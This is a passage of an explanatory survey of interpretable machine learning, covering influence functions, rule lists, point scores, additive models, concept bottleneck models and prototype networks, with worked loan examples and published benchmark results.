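Training-example explanations are most convincing when used to find faulty data. In one experiment, most of the children who had not returned to hospital were removed from a set of 20,000 diabetic patients, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many children. Its weights didn't reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one of these wrong predictions, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

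In another experiment, they used influence estimates to alter a single training image by an amount too small to see, then retrained only the top layer of a large image network. Attacking each correct prediction separately, they reversed 335 of 591. In that setting, the estimates evidently reflect a real effect of training images on predictions.

Estimates for groups are less reliable, which matters because a developer often suspects a whole batch of records, such as everything from one hospital, and rarely a single patient. In the bank example, the formula predicts that removing both borrowers who repaid would lower the score by 0.16, but the true fall is 0.2, so the relative error has doubled. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a correction that brings the estimates closer to the true effects. They show this for linear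 models, where the basic assumptions are much safer than in deep networks.

### From one case to the next

A correct explanation of one decision may be of little use for the next. The refused applicant with no advantages needs both steady income and low debt to be approved. Another refused applicant who already has low debt needs only steady income, and the rule "high debt", which fully explains the first refusal, doesn't apply to the second. Influence scores are also specific to one decision. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies them to text, defines each score for one test input, so a training example that raises the model's confidence in one prediction may lower it in another.

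Collecting more explanations covers more of a model's inputs, but how much more depends on the model. In *Nothing Else Matters*, an early version of the work on anchors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found two rules that together covered 65% of one model's inputs, and two that covered 81% of another's. Both models were simple over most of their range. In the 2018 tests, a single anchor covered on average between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases. For one of the reoffending models, the average was 4.8%, and ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half of the cases.

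Some faults cannot show up in any single explanation. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for a protected characteristic such as race. The lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Each applicant could receive an accurate explanation and find nothing wrong with it. Wachter and colleagues, who favour explaining individual decisions, accept that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better for uncovering systematic bias.

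## Models built as rules, trees, point scores and sums

If a model is short enough to read, people can check how it treats every applicant. The example bank could use a point score that gives each applicant one point for steady income and one for low debt, and approves anyone with two points. This rule matches all eight of the bank's current decisions. It needs no separate explanation, because an applicant who knows it can work out both the decision and what would change it.

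A rule this short rarely fits real data, and one that does still has to be found. The algorithms that search for readable models differ mainly in the form of model they produce.

### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. CORELS, the algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present, finds the list that minimises

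error + λ·K

where error is the share of training examples that the list gets wrong and K is its number of rules. With λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The formula resembles the objective for a readable copy of a black box, but here error means disagreement with real outcomes, such as who repaid.

With 100 candidate conditions there are about nine billion possible lists of five rules, so CORELS avoids checking them one by one. It builds each list starting from the first rule. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so the mistakes so far, plus λ for each rule so far, are the lowest total that any list with the same start can reach. If that minimum is no lower than the total for the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards every list with that start without checking it.

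Suppose the training data contain one applicant of each of the eight kinds, labelled with the bank's decisions. The list "if income is steady and debt is low, approve; otherwise refuse" makes no errors and has one rule, so it scores 0.01. Any list that begins "if income is steady, approve" misclassifies two of the eight applicants. It scores at least 0.26 whatever rules follow, so CORELS can drop it.

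Once CORELS has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that the best list it found is optimal, but only for the training data and among lists made from the candidate conditions. A model of another type could still be better.

Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to the Florida records that ProPublica had collected. One of the resulting lists predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

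- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Over ten splits of the data, lists like this one correctly predicted 66.5% of cases held out of training, compared with 66.0% for the proprietary COMPAS score.

Decision trees raise a similar search problem. Traditional algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose one question at a time and never reconsider it. This can fail even for the example bank. The best one-question tree makes as many errors as refusing everyone, so a greedy algorithm that measured only errors would find no improvement from a first question and would never reach the perfect two-question tree. Most greedy algorithms avoid this by minimising how mixed the groups are after each question, but that is only a proxy for accuracy.

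*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reports that trees from a full search are smaller and more accurate on average than greedy ones when the user tunes settings such as the size penalty. It also finds that this advantage does not shrink as data sets grow. A full search can be slow, so the method in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) searches thoroughly near the first question and greedily further down, then replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones.

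### Point scores

A scoring system is a linear model with few features and small whole-number weights, so people can add it up by hand. Doctors have developed hundreds of them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison, which the RiskSLIM algorithm produced from data. It gives up to two points for prior arrests, one for prior arrests under local ordinances and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts one for release at 40 or older.

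| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

RiskSLIM considers only whole-number weights from −10 to 10. It minimises a penalty for poor probability estimates plus λ for each feature with a non-zero weight. Rudin warns that fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights tends to lose accuracy. For example, the best linear copy of the bank's score has weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Scaling the largest to 1 and rounding gives every feature one point, including tenure. Approving applicants with at least two points then gets two of the eight wrong, and requiring three points gets one wrong. A search over whole numbers finds the weights 1, 1 and 0, which get none wrong.

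Searching for a point score is computationally hard, but RiskSLIM can finish within minutes for a moderate number of features. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand.

### Additive models

The two-point rule reproduces the bank's decisions but not its scores. Only applicants with both advantages reach the two-point threshold, so the threshold has the same effect on decisions as the product A·B. A numerical score has no threshold, so no sum of separate terms for each feature can match the bank's scores.

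Adding terms for pairs of features solves the problem. The general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a baseline. For yes-or-no outcomes, g usually converts a probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Each fⱼ is a curve that a reader can view as a graph, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are a widely used version.

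Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe how to train such a model. The algorithm first fits the single-feature curves by boosting, which adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting part of the remaining error. Every tree uses only one feature, so adding up a feature's trees gives its curve. The algorithm then ranks all pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining error and keeps the best few.

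It also shifts every term so that its average over the training data is zero. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the bank's score becomes a baseline of 0.425 plus four terms:

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.125 if steady, −0.125 if not |
| Debt | +0.125 if low, −0.125 if high |
| Tenure | +0.1 if long, −0.1 if short |
| Income and debt together | +0.125 if both are good or both are bad, −0.125 if only one is good |

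For the applicant with no advantages, this gives 0.425 − 0.125 − 0.125 − 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.2, exactly the bank's score. The last term is added because the two single-feature terms together subtract too much from an applicant with both unsteady income and high debt. Someone who looks at one term at a time could think it is a reward for having both problems, so even an exact, readable model can mislead.

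### The pneumonia model and its false lesson about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

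A rule-based system in the same project learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. Using the pattern to keep them out of hospital would have denied them the care that had protected them.

The researchers knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned, for instance about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive care. So they chose logistic regression for real patients despite its lower accuracy.

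Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on 9,847 patients from that study and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 terms, and the one for asthma again lowered the predicted risk. A user can set such a term to zero or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

The model also gave lower risks for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later AAAS conference abstract, says the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had no rule about it. The heart-rate curve exposed a data problem. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records used 0 for normal rates.

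Caruana and colleagues compared AUC on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

In both tasks the additive model with pairs was about as good as the best black box or better.

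Noticing the asthma problem still took medical knowledge. Caruana (2022) pointed out in lecture slides that the same curve would be correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care. Readers can see what the model does, but they have to know whether that suits its purpose.

Deleting a term may also leave much of a problem in place. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to detect past heart attacks from US health-survey answers. At the chosen threshold, its detection rate was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Removing every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other answers contained information related to sex.

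Also adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point. But separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 1.3 points, and this simpler fix works just as well on a black-box model. In this case, readability made the repair easier to inspect but not noticeably more effective.

### Rudin's case against the accuracy trade-off

Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A readable copy that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and any other copy is wrong for some of the people it is supposed to inform.

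Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes partly from her own projects. In work on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the results and then correcting the data brought much larger gains. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. She reports that readable models performed just as well, and an additive model from her group won a prize.

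The recidivism results also support Rudin, though less strongly than they seem to. COMPAS may not be a complicated model, since experts designed it from surveys and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison with random forests and other machine-learning methods is more informative, and Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy there either. But all the methods were wrong about a third of the time. If new arrests depend mostly on things the records leave out, a more flexible model would gain little accuracy.

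Simple models also leave less room for data-entry errors because they need fewer inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers. If clerks enter 1% of answers incorrectly, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms for a model with three inputs.

A readable model can still be unfair. None of the optimal lists used race, even when it was available. Yet the CORELS lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. In these data, black defendants tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Because the list is short, people can at least see where the difference comes from and argue about whether to allow it.

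### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, which consists of every model f in some family with

L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε

where L is the error, f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. A large and varied set is more likely to include a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove that simpler models exist in the set under certain assumptions. Roughly, there must be enough simple models that one of them comes close to a good complicated one.

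Measuring the whole set is usually impractical, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb. If several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, perform about equally well, the set is probably large. This correlation is not guaranteed to hold, but similar performance gives a developer a good reason to look for a simple model. There is much less reason to look when one black box clearly beats everything else.

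### Recent benchmarks on tables of data

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and ranked models by Elo, a rating based on pairwise wins. A model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. A second measure, improvability, is the average percentage by which the error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each data set.

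| Model, tuned and ensembled | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

By these ratings, the best model should beat the EBM on about 83% of data sets. The EBM is rated much closer to the best model than the linear model is. The ratings may overstate how well the EBM and the linear model can perform while staying readable, because an ensemble of several versions is harder to read than a single version.

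The leading black boxes have since improved. Many are tabular foundation models, neural networks pre-trained on large numbers of tables. A user gives the network the training records and a new case, and it returns a prediction without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) reports an October 2026 snapshot of the same benchmark in which the top foundation model had 1,957 points. LightGBM and XGBoost, two kinds of boosted trees, had 1,411 and 1,359.

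Foundation models also lead in lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the foundation model TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in its tests. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees.

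However, Elo measures how often a model wins and not by how much. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found almost no difference on their survey of 442,067 people, once they had removed two features that gave away a heart-disease diagnosis:

| Model | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | linear | 0.8405 |
| EBM | additive with pairs | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| TabPFN v2 | foundation model | 0.8395 |
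| TabICL | foundation model | 0.8440 |

Including the two features raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor.

Rudin seems right that readability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but benchmarks show that it sometimes does. On average, the best black boxes now have a real lead in accuracy on tables of data, though the lead is close to zero on some noisy problems. A bank can find out whether a black box would be more accurate on its own records only by training both kinds of model on them. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She also raises a stricter rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable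 model exists.

### Images and text

The case for black boxes is much stronger for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, and that a model using only a few pixels makes no sense. If the camera moves slightly, each pixel shows a different part of the scene, so a fixed curve relating one pixel's brightness to the prediction is of little use.

Words are better inputs for these models than pixels, but a word's meaning still depends on the words around it. A sum of scores for single words cannot capture "not bad". Adding terms for pairs of words could, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and many sentences depend on longer combinations or on word order.

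Engineers can first turn raw inputs into more useful features, but those features may themselves be hard to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to compete with a deep network. If a person cannot understand the features, knowing their weights explains little. For images, Rudin addresses this by building readable parts into a deep network.

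### Lipton's objection about size

Lipton argues that linear models, rules and trees are not inherently readable. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through its whole calculation for a given input in a reasonable time. This depends on the model's size as well as its form. A linear model with thousands of features, a long rule list or a deep tree may therefore be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

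The loan example supports him. One unit of a neural network is enough to compute the product A·B, because max(0, A + B − 1) equals 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network

0.2 + 0.5·max(0, A + B − 1) + 0.2·C

gives the bank's exact score for all eight kinds of applicant. Almost anyone could check it in a minute, which nobody could do for a linear model with 4,000 weights.

The hospital-readmission model of Caruana and colleagues is about that large, with 4,456 terms. They show the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, rather than the whole model, and suggest that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. Unlike the output of LIME, each term is an exact part of the calculation. But a doctor who sees six terms for one patient is reading a single-decision explanation, and could easily miss another problem like the one with asthma.

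Rudin describes a kind of large model whose individual decisions stay easy to explain. The model refuses a loan if at least one of many conditions holds, such as "a short credit history and a bad past trade". Even if there are hundreds of conditions, the bank can justify a refusal by showing the applicant just one that applies. But fixing that problem may not reverse the refusal, because other conditions may also apply.

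*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* formally defends the usual view. It calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its models' decisions take less computation to answer. By this definition, and under standard assumptions, linear models and trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. This doesn't refute Lipton, because the result concerns how computation grows across whole classes of models, while Lipton's point is about whether a person can follow a particular model.

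### Correlated features and equally good models

The weights in a small model can also be misleading when its features overlap. Suppose the bank uses the linear copy of its score, in which steady income has a weight of 0.25, and adds a feature for having a salaried job. If the same applicants have both steady income and a salaried job, any two weights that add up to 0.25 give identical scores, such as 0.25 and 0, or 0.5 and −0.25. An applicant who saw the second pair might conclude that the bank penalises salaried work, although each applicant gets the same score from either model.

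In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in these groups are at higher risk and may be more likely to get vaccinated, so without those features vaccination can look harmful. Additive models have the same weakness. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of the other features. The curves correctly describe how the model calculates a risk, but they don't show what causes the risk.

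A related problem is that when the Rashomon set is large, a small change in the data can produce a quite different model. The CORELS lists for the Florida records stayed much the same across the ten splits at λ = 0.005, but were less stable when a smaller λ allowed longer lists. Rudin considers this instability an advantage, because when many models are equally accurate, an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense or add further requirements without losing accuracy.

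That freedom is less dangerous here than with copies of a black box, because the published rules are the ones used to make the decisions. But the choice still affects people. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when they have both steady income and low debt, and only 1% of applicants have steady income and high debt. "Approve if income is steady" is then 99% accurate and shorter than the full rule. With λ = 0.02 and only one feature allowed per rule, CORELS would select this list over one with a second rule about debt, and that 1% of applicants would get loans they cannot repay.

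## Neural networks built to be readable

If the bank's applicants sent photographs of payslips and bank statements instead of filling in a form, the bank would need something to identify steady income and low debt in the pictures before it could apply a two-point rule. Older image classifiers used features that experts had designed, such as edge and texture detectors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of methods for image networks, explains that this made their reasoning fairly easy to follow, whereas a deep network learns its own features over many layers.

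Some researchers let the network learn its own features but specify what it must compute just before its answer. A concept bottleneck model computes a list of named concepts, and a prototype network computes how similar the input is to pieces of training pictures.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a simple way to convert an ordinary image network. The converted model consists of two functions:

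ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first function, g, turns a picture x into k concept values, such as one for "bone spurs". The second, f, predicts the final label from those values alone. To build the model, an engineer resizes one layer of the network to k units and trains each unit to match one concept. The training pictures therefore need concept labels as well as final labels, but new pictures need neither.

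Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising

Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ]

where the outer sum runs over training pictures and the inner one over concepts. L_Y penalises wrong labels, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. In sequential training, the engineer fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels instead.

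Koh and colleagues tried all three on two data sets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists use these concepts when they assign the grade, so the list suits the task unusually well. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

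| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, in grades. Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, using concepts lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

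f is a linear model for the birds but a small three-layer network for the knees, so for the knees even this last step is readable mainly in that its ten inputs have names. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, corrections by a person became less effective, for reasons they could not explain.

Such corrections are the main practical attraction. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that value, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the data. Correcting two concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. They call the bird results optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and every bird of a species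 has the same concept labels.

One knee model, however, was trained jointly with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), and replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased its error.

### Concept values that carry extra information

A small λ lets the network use its concept units to carry other information. Suppose the bank's network has units for steady income and long tenure but none for debt. The right decision still depends on debt, so joint training pushes the network to encode debt in the units it has. For applicants with steady income, the income unit could output 0.9 when debt is low and 0.6 when debt is high. Both values round to "steady", so the concept looks accurate, but f can screen out applicants with high debt by approving only those above 0.75.

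This model uses an applicant's debt in its decision but displays nothing about it. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 0.6 for an applicant with steady income and high debt, and corrects it to 1. The correction is accurate, but it makes the model approve a loan it had rightly refused.

Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define its main form as

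I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition holds when a predicted concept Ĉ reveals more about the label Y than the true concept C does. The paper's example is a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts records this, so the network may learn to encode signs of spread in the values it predicts for the biopsy concepts.

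Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee data by training models with a single concept unit. A predictor given the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with one unit had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten, so the single unit very likely encoded more than its own concept.

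Margeloiu and colleagues also made highlight maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because they suspect that existing map methods may not suit concept units.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training g separately is not enough to solve this problem, even though g then never receives the final labels. They took handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit is a four and that it is a five. The true answer to both is always no, so the correct labels give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the two probabilities predicted whether the digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared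 with 50% for guessing. The probabilities vary slightly with each digit's distance from the first network's decision boundary, and this variation carries information about the digit's shape.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. A predictor given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept. Giving the network a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't stop the leakage.

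### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts are uninformative about the label. An ordinary concept model was still highly accurate, which could only be due to leakage. Rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

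Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded concept values as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about a set of pictures. These seem to be separate problems. Rounding stops the value for "red wing" from carrying fine gradations of something else, but it doesn't stop a long list of meaningless concepts from identifying a picture.

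Rounding and independent training can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for models trained with only 22 bird concepts. An independently trained model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 additional unlabelled values. The paper argues that useful models need some leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that leakage is benign if corrections still work. To encourage benign leakage, training also minimizes the label loss computed after replacing all the concepts with their true values.

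The leaky model seemed to use its concepts sensibly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the leaky model's five largest weights with the independent model's, and on average 4.3 of them matched. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. Still, the accuracy gap means that for at least a quarter of the test birds, the leaky model was right and the independent one was wrong, and the 22 concepts are unlikely to show a user why.

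Corrections may not be safe either. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage while corrections still do arbitrarily large harm. They also trained models to identify birds using 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

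With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders in which the concepts were corrected, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Adding a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss cut that share to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small, averaging 0.0054 at the worst point, or 0.0004 with the penalty. They matter because an expert is far more likely to correct three concepts than all 50.

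Other fixes limit the information a concept unit can carry. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains the model so that each unit's value is predictable from its own concept. In the loan example, this would penalise a unit that sometimes outputs 0.6 and sometimes 0.9 for steady income, because knowing that income is steady isn't enough to predict which value the unit will give. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) directly penalises information about the label, and finds that the concepts then also reveal less about one another.

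*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures and retrains the model to test whether its predictions depend on what the concepts mean. If they do, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten classes. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage in its tests.

A low leakage score can be misleading, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much extra information about the label the concepts carried in four designs, using one training run each. A plain concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, and a design called ECBM scored only 0.0017. ECBM predicts the label from the picture rather than from its concepts, so the concepts carry almost no extra information about the label but also explain very little.

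### Concept lists written by language models

Labelling 112 concepts in thousands of pictures takes a lot of work. A language model can instead generate the list of concepts, for instance when prompted for the features that distinguish a woodpecker from other birds. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, then scores every picture against every phrase. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes "label-free" models that get their concept values this way. It also describes post-hoc concept models, which aim to keep the accuracy of an already trained black box by building the concept layer on its features.

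According to Espinosa Zarlenga, label-free models still tend to be less accurate than black boxes in their own developers' evaluations. They also need concepts that people can put into words and a large model that can recognise them, which specialised fields may not have.

Unless someone labels at least a sample of the pictures, nobody can measure how often the concept values are right. The score for "red belly" might respond to a particular species, or to the kind of branch it sits on, and the model would still call it "red belly". High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are right, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage increases with the number of concepts even when the concepts are random.

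*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) makes the broader criticism that concept models offer no way to check whether a learned concept matches what people mean by it. It proposes tying each concept to example image parts that a person can look at.

### Prototype networks

Image parts were already the basis of ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, developed in a team that included Rudin. It needs no concept labels. To classify a bird, it works as follows:

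1. An ordinary image network converts the picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of several hundred numbers.
2. The model measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length. Every species has ten prototypes.
3. For each prototype, the model takes the closest patch and converts its distance into a similarity score.
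4. A weighted sum of the similarity scores gives each species a total, and the highest total wins.

The similarity score is

log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

Training pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own species and pushes them away from those of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of that species, so software can display it as a piece of a real photograph. Finally, it adjusts the weights in the sum, pushing those between a prototype and other species towards zero so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

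In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototype head, and its wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these would add about 10.9 points to the species' total. Anyone can check this sum, as they could check a point score for a loan.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six different image networks. Its accuracy on cropped bird pictures ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the corresponding plain network to 2.9 points above it. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, comparable to some of the best networks of the time. But three models with ten prototypes for each of 200 species have 6,000 prototypes in total, so Lipton's objection about size applies to the combined model.

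### Similarity to a network and to a person

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar, so only tests can support it.

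Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, ran two such tests on bird photographs. In the first, they added noise too faint for people to see, changing each affected pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. In one picture, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change but matched the stomach afterward, with an even higher score. The networks still identified the species correctly in all the altered pictures, so their accuracy did not reveal that the explanations had become wrong.

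In a second test, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the pictures of half the species, as could happen when a data set combines several sources. The trained networks found strong matches between prototypes and compressed test pictures, but the scores dropped sharply when the networks received the original versions, which look nearly identical to people. Compression had evidently become part of how the networks measured similarity between patches, and a user who sees two matching wings side by side has no way to know this.

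These results are individual examples, so they don't show how often prototypes mislead in ordinary use. A mismatch is easy to spot on a bird but would be much harder to spot in a medical scan, where doctors might hope to learn something new from the prototypes. Training on altered pictures made the networks more robust but less accurate.

Later work has found other problems. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) reports that several prototypes often end up representing the same region of a bird, because the pressure to classify correctly outweighs the penalties meant to spread them out. It proposes replacing those penalties with a strict geometric constraint. *OPAL* (2026) points out that some fixes create new problems. LucidPPN, for example, separates colour from shape but relies on a separate part-discovery network to align its prototypes, so users have a second learned component to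 trust.

### The opaque first step

Rule lists and point scores for tabular data start from facts that a person can look up, such as the number of prior arrests. In concept and prototype networks, the readable step starts from the outputs of a deep network, which produces them in a way nobody can read. This makes these image networks the weakest of the readable-by-design methods.

On the knee data, the final function, f, had an error of 0.44 when it used concepts predicted by g, the opaque part of the model. When Margeloiu and colleagues supplied the true values of all ten concepts, the same function had an error of 0.16. This suggests that most of the error came from g, so studying f would do little to explain it.

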